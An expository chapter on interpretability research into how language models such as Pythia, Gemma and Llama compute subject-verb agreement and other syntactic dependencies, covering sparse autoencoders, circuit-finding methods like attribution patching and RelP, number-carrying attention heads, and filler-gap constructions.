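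## Sparse features and neurons that make up agreement circuits

A single direction can encode the outcome of number agreement, but a model needs several steps to compute it. In "The girls that the teacher sees have", the model must detect that "girls" is plural, carry that number past "that the teacher sees", and raise the score of "have". To separate these steps, researchers look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that carries out a behaviour. They must first choose what to use as components. Individual coordinates of a model's vectors are usually polysemantic (each responds to several unrelated things), so a circuit made of them is hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders provide an alternative set of components.

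### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation vector **x** as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary:

**x** = *f*₁**v**₁ + *f*₂**v**₂ + … + *f*ₙ**v**ₙ + **b** + **ε**.

Each **v**ᵢ is a feature, a fixed direction of length 1, and *f*ᵢ is its activation. The vector **b** is a constant, and **ε** is the error, the part of **x** that the dictionary fails to reproduce. In the simplest design, the SAE computes the activations as

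*f*ᵢ = max(0, **w**ᵢ · (**x** − **b**) + *c*ᵢ),

where **w**ᵢ and *c*ᵢ are learned. Training minimises

|**ε**|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ).

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second pushes most activations to zero. Suppose **x** = (3, 4.2), **b** = 0, λ = 0.1 and the dictionary contains the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features reproduce **x** exactly with activations of 3 and 4.2, for a loss of 0.1 × 7.2 = 0.72. The third feature alone, with an activation of 5, gives (3, 4), which leaves an error of (0, 0.2) and a loss of 0.04 + 0.5 = 0.54. Training therefore favours the single feature, despite its error, because the total loss is lower.

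Training an SAE uses no labels such as "singular", so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature responds to. Because feature activations can't be negative, a single feature can't encode plural as a positive value and singular as a negative one, and an SAE typically needs separate features for the two.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used SAEs to find agreement circuits in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For Pythia, the researchers trained one SAE on the word embeddings and three in each of the six layers, for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Each SAE represents vectors of 512 coordinates with 32,768 features. For Gemma, they used the public Gemma Scope SAEs. An earlier version of the paper (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports that the SAEs' reconstruction error accounts for 1 to 15% of the variance in Pythia's activations.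 The method keeps this error as another part of the model, so the SAE's reconstruction plus the error still equals the original activation **x**, and the model behaves as before.

### Estimating the effect of every feature

Marks and colleagues call each feature or error at a particular token position a node. They rank nodes by indirect effect, as in causal mediation analysis, but measure the effect as the change in *m* = log P(are) − log P(is) instead of as a ratio. On this scale, the neuron that doubled the odds in the earlier worked example has an effect of log 2 = 0.69.

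An exact measurement requires a separate run for each node, and Pythia's 19 SAEs have over 600,000 features at each position. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. If a node *a* in "The teacher" takes its value from "The teachers", then

effect ≈ (∂*m*/∂*a*) × (value of *a* in "The teachers" − value of *a* in "The teacher").

Attribution patching needs one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes the derivatives for all nodes together. But it assumes that *m* changes at a constant rate as *a* changes. Suppose *a* rises from 0 to 3 and *m* = max(0, *a* − 1). The true effect is 2, but the slope at 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0. Integrated gradients (IG) averages the slope over several points between the two values. With ten points at 0.3, 0.6, …, 3, the slope is 1 at seven of them, and the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. Marks and colleagues found that attribution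 patching underestimates effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they used IG with ten points.

They averaged the estimates over many pairs of prompts and kept the nodes whose effect, positive or negative, exceeded a threshold. They selected the connections between nodes with a similar calculation. Because this method scores nodes individually, it can miss features that matter only in combination. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* instead learns a mask that keeps or drops each feature, much as De Cao and colleagues did for LSTM units. On tasks that include subject-verb agreement, it reports smaller circuits than the threshold method finds.

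### Faithfulness and completeness

To test a circuit *C*, researchers set every node outside it to its average value over the dataset and measure how strongly the model still prefers the right verb. Call the average preference *m*(*C*). Let *m*(*M*) be the preference of the full model and *m*(∅) the preference when every node has its average value. Then

Faithfulness = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)]

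Completeness = [*m*(*M* without *C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)].

Suppose the full model prefers the right verb by 3.5, and by 0.5 when every node is set to its average value. If the circuit alone gives 2.9, its faithfulness is 2.4/3 = 0.8. If the model without the circuit gives 0.8, the circuit's completeness is 0.3/3 = 0.1. Lower completeness is better, so a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. A completeness of 0.6 would mean that the model can do much of the task without the circuit, perhaps because it has backup components.

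### Circuits in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B

Marks and colleagues adapted the prompts of Finlayson and colleagues into four sets. Within each pair, only the number of the subject changes.

| Sentence type | Example | Right verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The **parents** | are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the **managers** | like |
| Across a relative clause | The **athlete** that the managers like | does |
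| Across a prepositional phrase | The **secretaries** near the cars | have |

For comparison, they also built circuits from neurons. Like Finlayson and colleagues, they use "neuron" to mean one coordinate of a vector, not a hidden unit of an MLP. The table gives approximate sizes, based on averages over the four sentence types in prompts they had not used to find the circuits.

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
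|---|---|---|
| Feature-circuit nodes that account for most of the performance | 100 | 500 |
| Neurons that account for half of the performance | 1,500 | 50,000 |
| Feature-circuit nodes to ablate to eliminate the performance | A few | A few |
| Neurons to ablate to eliminate the performance | Hundreds | Thousands |

The feature circuits are far smaller, but the comparison isn't quite fair, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, because some of their nodes are errors, and each error node is a whole vector, with 512 coordinates in Pythia. Removing the errors of the attention and MLP outputs makes the circuits perform somewhat worse, while removing those of the residual stream severely reduces performance. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* likewise reports that ablating the residual-stream errors in Gemma-2-2B's circuit for relative clauses completely destroys performance. The errors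 may contain number information that the dictionary misses, or something more general that the model needs for any prediction.

The scores also cover only the later two thirds of each circuit, because the early layers mostly process particular words and the test prompts contain different words from the prompts used to find the circuits. The scores therefore don't measure the features that recognise "secretaries" as plural.

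### Following the number across a relative clause

To see how a circuit works, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until they could label every feature by hand. For agreement across a relative clause, this left 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. They describe the following route, shown here for "The girls that the teacher sees":

1. At "girls", noun-number features detect a plural noun.
2. Other features detect that a relative clause or prepositional phrase has started.
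3. At "sees", further features detect the end of the clause, and the model uses the boundary features to move the number of "girls" to this position.
4. Verb-form features in the last layers raise the scores of plural verbs such as "have".

The noun-number features also promote matching verb forms in general through a pathway that doesn't include the boundary features. Since the model predicts the verb at "sees", this signal must also reach that position through attention.

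Gemma also has features that Marks and colleagues call noun phrase number trackers. They detect the number of the noun that heads a phrase and stay active on every token until the phrase ends. "The girls that the teacher sees" is a single noun phrase, so a plural tracker should remain active from "girls" to "sees". The trackers promote matching verbs at each of these tokens, most strongly at the last. They resemble unit 776 of the English LSTM, which also keeps track of a plural subject through the words between subject and verb.

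Both circuits have a faithfulness of only 0.21, so the labelled nodes account for about a fifth of the models' performance. The remaining nodes may serve the same function with weaker features, or they may do something else. The labels also depend on judgement, and Marks and colleagues warn that they may vary between annotators.

### Shared features and sentence structure

According to the 2024 version of the study, Pythia's circuits for relative clauses and prepositional phrases share over 85% of their features. Both overlap less with the circuits for simple sentences and for verbs inside a relative clause, two cases where the verb directly follows its subject. Finlayson and colleagues found the same division between subjects next to the verb and subjects separated from it.

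Both "that the managers like" and "near the cars" modify the head noun of the subject, so a model that represented noun phrases could treat them alike. The overlap in features is evidence against a separate procedure for each construction, but it is weaker evidence that the model represents phrase structure. Any circuit that links a distant subject to its verb needs noun-number and verb-form features, so their reuse is not strong evidence of how the model identifies the subject. Determining that requires examining the boundary features.

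A feature that responds at the start of a modifier may only be responding to words such as "that" and "near". If so, the circuit could be using a shortcut and ignoring any noun that follows a preposition or "that". The end of a modifier is harder to detect from individual words, because "near the cars" ends in a noun and "that the managers like" ends in a verb. Two further constructions would help to show whether a feature tracks modifiers or individual words. "The girl the teacher sees" has a relative clause without "that", while in "The girl knows that the teacher sees", "that" introduces a clause that does not modify a noun. A feature that tracks modifiers should respond to the first but not the second.

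Sparse features also affect syntactic predictions that don't involve number. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) applies the same method to garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards a wrong analysis. In "After the girl visited the teacher smiled", "the teacher" first looks like the object of "visited" but turns out to be the subject of "smiled". The circuits the study found contain 65 features in Pythia-70M and 182 in Gemma-2-2B, excluding those that were hard to interpret. Some features raise the probability of a continuation that fits one analysis, and others favour the alternative. The features' labels come from manual inspection, so the same doubt about individual words applies.

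### Circuits made of ordinary MLP neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neuron circuits look large only because earlier studies chose the wrong neurons and ranked them inaccurately. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with the four sentence types from Marks and colleagues, using 300 prompt pairs per type to find each circuit and another 40 to evaluate it.

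Their first change concerns where in the MLP they measure. The output of an MLP is the sum of the fixed vectors that its hidden units, the MLP neurons, contribute in proportion to their activations:

**m** = *h*₁**d**₁ + *h*₂**d**₂ + … + *h*ₖ**d**ₖ.

This sum is the MLP's down-projection, and in Llama 3.1 8B each vector **d**ᵢ has 4,096 coordinates. If one hidden unit detects plural subjects, a search through the hidden units can find it as a single node, while a search through the coordinates of **m** finds its effect spread over thousands of them. The MLP's nonlinear function also acts on each hidden unit separately, which favors using individual units for particular purposes, but no such function acts on the separate output coordinates. When Arora and colleagues switched from output coordinates to hidden units, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. With IG as the ranking method,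 the hidden-unit circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

The second change was to replace IG with relevance patching, or RelP. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, developed the method at about the same time as Arora and colleagues. It keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the derivative with a coefficient ρ:

effect ≈ ρ × (value of *a* in the other prompt − value of *a* in the original prompt).

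To compute ρ, RelP runs the backward pass through a simplified copy of the model, in which the nonlinear parts behave like fixed multiplications:

- Attention weights stay at the values they had for the original prompt, so only the copied information can change.
- The number by which each normalisation step divides a vector stays constant.
- The activation function *x*·σ(*x*) becomes *x* times a constant, the value that σ(*x*) had in the original run. At *x* = −1.28, the function's slope is almost exactly 0, although its output is −0.28. An ordinary derivative would therefore give the unit no credit, while RelP uses σ(−1.28) = 0.22.
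- Where the model multiplies two activations, each receives half the credit. For 3 × 4 = 12, multiplying each factor by its derivative would give both a credit of 12, or 24 in total. Halving gives each 6, and the total is correct.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP estimates with activation patching results on another task, in which a model must name the person who receives an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's improvement over attribution patching was smaller for attention outputs. On subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, RelP found feature circuits about as faithful as those found with integrated gradients (IG), using one backward pass instead of ten.

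With both changes, about 200 MLP neurons in Llama gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Arora and colleagues tested these circuits in the original model, so the simplified backward pass affects only which neurons they select. They report further support from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

This test averages only the MLP neurons outside the circuit and leaves the attention heads running, so a perfect score doesn't show that 200 neurons perform agreement on their own. The baseline *m*(∅) still includes what the heads contribute without the MLPs, and faithfulness measures only what the MLPs add to it. The circuits of Marks and colleagues combine nodes from the embeddings, attention, MLPs and residual stream, so their 100 or 500 nodes are not directly comparable with the 200 neurons. The fair comparison is with SAEs on Llama's MLP outputs, where the neurons do about as well.

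### Features that change from one training run to the next

SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights learn partly different features. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the features that seem most important are the least likely to reappear. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal most damaged next-word prediction had no counterpart in a second SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

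They trace the problem to massive activations, extremely large values that many transformers produce in a few coordinates at certain tokens. These values can place up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. Suppose that direction is (1, 0) and the SAE has to reconstruct (10, 0). It could use the feature (1, 0) with an activation of 10, or the features (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) with activations of 8.33 each, since their second coordinates cancel. Removing either feature from the pair leaves a large stray value in the second coordinate, which can disrupt the model. The removed feature then looks important, although another training run might have used a different pair.

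Delisle and Tan tested two remedies. The first removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards. The second kept the old SAE but excluded features aligned with that direction from the ranking. To see whether these remedies gave better features for controlling a model, they selected five of the top 50 features and replaced their activations with values from another sentence. An intervention succeeded if it reversed the preference between "is" and "are" when the other sentence had a different subject number, but not when only another noun had changed. The table gives the success rates in percent.

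| Model | Original ranking | Aligned features excluded | Direction removed before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0 | 31.9 | 37.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64–65 | 64–65 | 64–65 |

In Gemma-2-2B, five features are often enough to change the verb, but in GPT-2 and Qwen even the corrected rankings rarely provide such a set. GPT-2 and Qwen may still have number features outside the top 50, because the features are ranked by their general importance for next-word prediction.

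For the same reason, the zeros in the table don't undermine the circuits of Marks and colleagues, who ranked features by their effect on the verb. Their Pythia SAEs also penalise the sum of the activations, which in the example is 10 for the single feature and 16.7 for the pair. In all eight models where Delisle and Tan tested SAEs with this penalty, 95 to 100% of the top 50 features recurred in other runs. Gemma-2-2B, the other model Marks and colleagues studied, didn't show the problem with any type of SAE.

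### What dictionaries add beyond neurons

The main argument for SAEs used to be that neuron circuits were too large to study, but the results on Llama weaken it considerably for MLPs. Neurons are also exact parts of the model, so they leave no error term. They require no extra training, which makes it easier to compare many checkpoints of one model, although some researchers have followed SAE features across checkpoints too.

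SAEs still have an advantage in the residual stream, which has no hidden units of its own. Analyzing neurons can identify which MLP units write or read a number signal there, but not what else the vector contains. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) found such a signal without an SAE, using activation patching to locate an attention head in Gemma 2B that writes the subject's number as a direction. Later neurons read this direction to promote the right verb. The same direction can reverse the verb's number in both English and Spanish.

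The other possible advantage is that features are easier to interpret. Crowdworkers rated Pythia's features as significantly more interpretable than its neurons. Marks and colleagues also used the feature labels to improve a classifier that had been trained only on biographies of male professors and female nurses to tell the two professions apart. They ablated 55 of the 67 features in its circuit because those 55 seemed irrelevant to profession, and many were related to gender. The Pythia classifier's accuracy on gender-balanced biographies rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. They could not do the same with neurons, because hardly any were interpretable.

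However, those neurons were again coordinates of vectors, including MLP outputs, not the hidden units that Arora and colleagues studied. On a question that requires finding a city's state and then the state's capital, they found small groups of hidden units that encode the intermediate steps and can change Llama's answer. A direct comparison for agreement would label the 200 hidden units and an equally faithful set of SAE features, then test which labels better predict how the model responds to constructions left out of the analysis, such as relative clauses without "that".

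## The path from subject to verb inside a transformer

To continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is", a transformer needs at least one attention head to bring the grammatical number of "key" to the last word. Researchers have found such a head in two small models and understand fairly well what information it carries. It is much less clear how the head finds the subject rather than the attractor, "cabinet".

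### What an attention head computes

At the position where the model predicts the verb, a head computes a query vector **q**. At that position and every earlier one, it also computes a key **k**ⱼ and a value **v**ⱼ. The weight on position *j* is

*a*ⱼ = exp(**q** · **k**ⱼ / √*d*) / Σᵢ exp(**q** · **k**ᵢ / √*d*),

where *d* is the length of the key vectors. The weights add up to 1, and the head's output is the weighted sum

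**o** = *a*₁**v**₁ + *a*₂**v**₂ + … ,

which the model multiplies by a fixed matrix and adds to the residual stream. The query and keys therefore determine where the head attends, and the values determine what it copies.

Suppose one coordinate of the value vector is +1 at a plural noun, −1 at a singular noun and 0 elsewhere. In "The keys to the cabinet", attention weights of 0.6 on "keys" and 0.1 on "cabinet" give 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, a plural signal. Swapping the two weights gives −0.5, a singular signal. The values are the same in both cases and depend only on whether each word is a singular or plural noun, so all the syntactic information in this example is in the attention weights.

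### The circuit in Pythia-1b

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, by Yao and colleagues, follows the number signal from start to finish in the fully trained Pythia-1b. This model has 16 layers, numbered from 0, with eight heads and 8,192 MLP neurons in each. The researchers looked for the circuit with pairs such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". The route has three steps:

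1. At the subject, ten neurons in the MLPs of layers 1 to 12 respond to plural nouns.
2. Head 7 of layer 13, or L13 H7, copies the number to the last word.
3. At the last word, eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 change the scores of the verbs. Three favour the verb that matches the subject, and five oppose it.

None of the ten subject neurons detects singulars. One neuron in layer 5 has an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11 on words that aren't nouns. The model thus seems to represent singular as the absence of plural. Solinsky and Pakhomov found signs of this arrangement, called privative, in the much smaller Pythia-70m. Yao and colleagues suspect that the MLP of layer 0 creates the number signal, so they call the subject neurons amplifiers.

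The neurons at the last word handle singular and plural more evenly. One in layer 14 has an average activation of 2.88 after plural subjects and −0.06 after singular ones, and it promotes "are", "were" and "have". Another averages 1.67 after singular subjects and −0.05 after plural ones, and it promotes "is", "was" and "has". The five opposing neurons make the model worse at agreement, and it is unclear why the model has them. Setting them all to their average values increases the model's preference for the right verb by about a quarter.

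### Necessity and sufficiency

Both measures use the agreement gap *G*, the average log-odds of the right verb over the wrong one. For the intact model, *G* is 3.48, or odds of about 32 to 1.

When the researchers set every component of the circuit to its average activation, the gap falls to 0.76, or odds of about 2 to 1, so

Necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%.

Changing the number of the subject would take the gap from 3.48 to −3.48. Swapping only the circuit's activations takes it to −2.29, so

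Sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%.

The model now favours the originally wrong verb by about 10 to 1. For comparison, Yao and colleagues applied both tests to L13 H7 together with every MLP neuron in layers 1 to 12 at the subject and in layers 14 and 15 at the last word. That set has about 6,000 times as many neurons as the circuit but scores only slightly higher, at 83% and 88%.

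Most of the circuit's score comes from the attention head L13 H7, which reaches 67% and 68% on its own. When the researchers replace the head's output, they override anything the ten subject neurons send through it, so the combined scores are weak evidence about those neurons. Tracing each neuron's effect separately is a better test, and it shows that most of the top-ranked neurons act through this head.

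It is less certain whether ten subject neurons are enough. When the researchers replaced the values of all the other MLP neurons in the larger set with those from sentences with the opposite subject number, the gap stayed at 3.54, which suggests the others add little, provided the head was free to respond to the change. But in a separate analysis, it took about 31 of the top-ranked subject neurons to reach 50% on both measures.

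### One direction within the head

The value output of L13 H7 has 256 dimensions. Yao and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a single direction in it that controls the verb.

| Part of the head's output | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 dimensions | 67% | 68% |
| The one direction | 71% | 71% |
| The other 255 dimensions | −5% | −3% |

The negative scores mean that changing the other dimensions slightly strengthened the model's preference for the original verb. The head therefore carries only one value that matters for agreement.

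The direction that DAS found has an effect nearly the same size as swapping the whole head, which makes it more likely that DAS found the head's normal signal. A direction that the model doesn't normally use would probably have a much larger effect, because the training rewards any change towards the other verb.

### Other sentences, and one that breaks the circuit

The researchers found the circuit using sentences with prepositional phrases, then tested it unchanged on other constructions. They also tested it on 80 sentence openings from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and wrote the versions with the opposite grammatical number by hand.

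| Sentence type | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The *guard* near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The *guard* that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The *guard* that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing in between | The *guard* | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText | The *origins* of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

The circuit also works with new words. Its sufficiency was 82% with 13 new subjects and 85% with 36 new verb pairs such as "runs" and "run". The verb result shows that the circuit isn't specific to forms of "be" and "have".

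An adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", lowers sufficiency to 42%. The intact model handles these sentences well, with a gap of 3.70, slightly larger than without the adverb. Swapping the circuit only reduces the gap to 0.56, so the model still favours the original verb. Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight later neurons work only directly after a noun phrase. The relevant condition may be that the subject phrase has just ended, which is true of every sentence type in the table. It can't be that the last word is a noun, because the circuit also handles "The guard that the doctor liked" well, and that ends in a verb. The researchers did not test the head separately on sentences with an adverb, so the head could also be causing the failure.

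Yao and colleagues don't claim that the circuit is complete or as small as possible. They chose 21 candidate neurons, most of them with relevance patching (RelP) and a few by hand because their outputs pointed along number directions found with DAS. They then removed the three that mattered least. They also left out several routes:

- A second head, L15 H2, carries a weaker number signal, with a score of about 14%.
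- Some MLP neurons at the preposition contribute to agreement.
- Averaging the MLP of layer 0 at the subject makes the model much worse at predicting the verb, whereas doing the same in layer 5 has almost no effect. The researchers excluded layer 0 because the damage seemed too general.

All the figures describe one trained model, and the heads that carry number differ between training runs and even between stages of one run.

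### A similar head in Gemma 2B

Ferrando and Costa-jussà had found a similar route two years earlier, in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*. They studied Gemma 2B, an 18-layer model from Google, using pairs such as "The executive that embarrassed the manager" and "The executives that embarrassed the manager". In the early layers, replacing the vector at the subject changes the verb. At layer 13, attention brings the subject's number to the last word, and the head with the largest effect there is again head 7. The match is a coincidence, because head numbers don't correspond across models.

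Ferrando and Costa-jussà applied principal component analysis to this head's outputs. The direction of greatest variation clearly separated singular from plural subjects. This is independent support for the one-dimensional signal in Pythia-1b, because principal component analysis uses neither number labels nor verb scores.

One neuron in the layer 13 MLP then converts much of the head's output into a preference for singular or plural verbs. Gemma's neurons multiply two weighted sums of their input, one of which first passes through a nonlinear function, so their activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative. This neuron promotes "are" and "were" when its activation is positive, and "is", "has" and "was" when it is negative. The head's output raises the activation for plural subjects and lowers it for singular ones. Gemma uses this single neuron for a task that Pythia-1b divides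 between singular and plural neurons. Gemma also has a head in layer 17 that works against the correct verb, much as five neurons do in Pythia.

The same head had the largest effect in Spanish, in sentences such as "El ingeniero que ayudó al cantante era" ("The engineer who helped the singer was"). Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the number direction from 50 English examples and added it to the head's output in Spanish sentences with singular subjects. Gemma switched to plural verbs such as "eran", and subtracting the direction from sentences with plural subjects made it switch to singular verbs. Most of the other likely next words stayed the same. The intervention was strong because the added vector was as long as the head's whole output, but a direction specific to English should not have changed Spanish verbs.

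The Spanish evidence shows less precisely which word the number comes from. The two sentences of an English pair differ only in the subject noun, but in Spanish the article and the verb of the relative clause change too ("*Los ingenieros* que *ayudaron*"), so the head could copy number from any of the three words.

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar et al., 2026) extended the comparison to 29 languages and five model families, including Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Each prompt names a verb and ends with a pronoun, and the model has to supply the matching verb form. Within each model, the heads that affected the verb form were more alike between two languages with agreement than between a language with agreement and one without. English, which marks agreement only in forms such as "speaks", resembled the languages with agreement more closely when the prompt required such a form.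 Because the pronoun comes right before the verb and no other noun competes with it, the heads need to copy person and number but hardly need to search for the subject.

Searches based on attention heads alone don't always find a compact circuit. Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, selected heads one at a time from the 144 in GPT-2 Small. For prompts like "Alice", where the next word should be "walks" and not "walk", 12 heads reached 65% accuracy and the full model 70%. Neither is far above the 50% expected from guessing. For plural subjects such as "Alice and Bob", 23 heads reached 53% and the full model 88%. Prompts that combined plurals with negation, past tense and other complications required 125 heads. The search left out MLP neurons and could miss heads that matter only in combination, which may explain the poor results. Africa also warns that many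 of the heads may simply attend to the first word.

### How the head finds the subject

In "The guard near the doctors", the attractor is the last word, so its number is present at the prediction position without any attention head moving it there. Yet the plural neuron in layer 14 of Pythia-1b is almost inactive after singular subjects, averaging −0.06, even though the test set balances singular and plural attractors. By that layer, the model must therefore keep the subject's number separate from the attractor's. It may use different directions for the two, as BERT does for nouns and verbs.

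To find out where L13 H7 gets its signal, Yao and colleagues swapped only what the head copies from one position at a time. The effect was 0.380 for the subject, 0.184 for the preposition and 0.016 for the attractor. The attractor figure shows that little of the *subject's* number had reached the attractor's position by layer 13. It doesn't show that the head ignores the attractor. Both sentences of a pair contain the same attractor, so the value the head copies from it would barely change even if the head gave it a large weight. Testing the head's response to attractors requires pairs that differ in the attractor, such as "The guard near the doctor" and "The guard near the doctors".

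The result for the preposition shows that some earlier head had already copied the subject's number to "near". In Gemma, too, "that" and the verb after it receive the subject's number in the middle layers. The mechanism could therefore be a simple relay, in which an early head copies number from each word to the next and a later head reads it from the first preposition or "that". Such a relay would work for many of the test sentences even if the model had no representation of what a subject is. But it doesn't explain the direct route from the subject, which is about twice as strong in Pythia-1b.

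The model is unlikely to use the simplest shortcut, copying from the first noun. Yao and colleagues tested sentences such as "At the office, the guard near the doctors", where the first noun is not the subject. The model's gap rose to 4.33, and swapping the circuit still had 85% of the possible effect. A head that read only "office" would carry no information about "guard". But a rule that skips nouns after prepositions would still give the right answer.

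Solinsky and Pakhomov propose a more syntactic mechanism. In their hypothesis, the key at the subject and the query at the later word share a component that represents "subject", so their dot product is large and the head copies number from the subject's position. Earlier layers would have to identify which noun is the subject and record this in the noun's vector.

Some evidence from BERT fits this idea. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (2023) traces the path along which a small change in each word would most affect the choice of verb. In the last layer, 76% of the subject's effect runs through the keys, which affect where heads attend. The effect is stronger for the subject than for attractors. The paper only speculates that this reflects the model weighing the subject against the attractors. Keys could also encode a noun's position, so their importance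 alone doesn't show that they mark subjects.

Finlayson and colleagues found no consistent pattern for attention heads when they changed the subject's number. When they set parts of the attention to zero, the effects were more consistent across sentence types. They suggest that information about structure is spread over many heads in the uppermost layers.

Some attention heads attend from verbs to their subjects, but this alone does not show that they affect the model's predictions. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested four such heads in GPT-2 Small. After openings such as "The woman by the window is", they compared the probabilities of "amused", which suits the woman, and "dusty", which suits the window. On their scale, 1 means that the probabilities favor "amused" as strongly as they do after "The woman is", and 0 means that the two words compare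 as they do after "The window is".

The average was 0.94 for the intact model and fell to 0.72 when Timkey and Linzen forced all four heads to attend only to "window" at the verb, so GPT-2 still mostly treated the woman as the subject. The four heads were not significantly more influential than four random heads on this measure, but they narrowly were on a second measure that covers the whole vocabulary.

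This experiment doesn't test number agreement directly, because the prompt already contained the verb and the experiment redirected the heads only at that position. GPT-2 has to choose between "is" and "are" one word earlier. But the experiment does show that a head's attention pattern is poor evidence of its importance. Conversely, Gemma's main number head spreads its attention broadly over the sentence, while the head with the second-largest effect, L17H4, focuses on the subject noun.

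Redundancy is one likely reason why redirecting the four heads did so little. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) removes most of that redundancy by training transformers with two layers and one head per layer on artificial agreement sentences with up to three attractors. A special token at the end marked where the model had to give the verb's number, and only the subject indicated that number. The models were over 99% accurate. In three of four training runs, preventing the final token from attending to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to about 50%, the level of guessing. In the fourth, this required blocking attention in both layers. Agreement can therefore depend entirely on a single attention link when a model has no alternative. Models trained on ordinary English have less need to depend on a single link, because they have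 many heads and their training sentences often mark the subject's number on other words too.

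## Filler-gap, negative polarity and pronoun dependencies

Number agreement is one of several ways a word can depend on another word much earlier in the sentence. If a model has a general method for tracking such links, it should use the same components for other dependencies. Researchers have looked in particular at filler-gap, negative polarity and pronoun dependencies.

- A filler-gap dependency links a displaced phrase, the filler, to the empty position where it belongs, the gap. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", so nothing needs to follow the verb. In "I know that the man liked", the verb still needs an object, such as "him".
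- A negative polarity item (NPI) is a word such as "any" or "ever" that needs a licensor, often a negation. "No athlete has won any medals" is acceptable, but "The athlete has won any medals" is not.
- A reflexive pronoun must match the noun it refers to, its antecedent, in number and gender. "The boys hurt themselves" is acceptable, but "The boys hurt himself" is not.

### One direction for seven constructions

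Many linguistic theories hold that all constructions with fillers share an underlying structure, however different they look. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tests whether they also share structure inside Pythia-1.4B, using pairs of sentence openings for seven constructions.

| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler | Expected next word |
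|---|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked | I know that the man liked | . / him |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked | I wonder if the man liked | . / him |
| Direct question | Who did the man like | Did the man like | ? / him |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | The boy and the man liked | was / him |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | It was clear that the man liked | . / the boy |
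| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | That the man liked | was / it |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked | Actually, the man liked | . / the boy |

They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction that changes the model's next-word prediction when its value is swapped between the two sentences of a pair. To test whether constructions share such a direction, they trained it on six constructions and applied it to a seventh. The direction had a significantly larger effect on the seventh construction than on two controls, at every word from the filler to the verb. Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters gave similar results.

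One control was subject-verb agreement. The other used sentences with the same expected next words as the filler-gap pairs but no filler, as in "Last night some man ran" (followed by a full stop) and "Yesterday that boy liked" (followed by "him"). It should reveal whether a direction merely raises the probability of a full stop. But this control is informative only at the verb, because nothing earlier in these sentences indicates which ending is right, so a swap at an earlier word could have little effect.

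The shared direction transferred less well when one sentence had an animate filler ("who") and the other an inanimate one ("what"), even within a single construction, so it isn't purely structural. The usual linguistic account of fillers doesn't include animacy. Some of the difference may come from the expected words, since "him" suits only an animate object.

Boguraev and colleagues also trained directions on one construction at a time. Rare constructions tended to benefit more from directions learned on other constructions, and directions learned on common constructions transferred slightly better. The two exceptions were topicalization, which is rare but benefited little, and relative clauses, which are the most common construction but yielded directions that transferred poorly. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to how little these constructions have in common with the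 rest. That is plausible, but they offered the explanation after seeing the results, and seven constructions are too few to separate the effects of frequency and similarity.

Transfer to longer sentences was weaker. A direction trained on one-clause sentences worked up to "woman" in "I know who the woman said that the man liked". At that point, the model cannot yet tell that a second clause will follow. The effect dropped at "said" and recovered gradually towards "liked". If the model simply held the filler until a gap appeared, the direction should have worked throughout.

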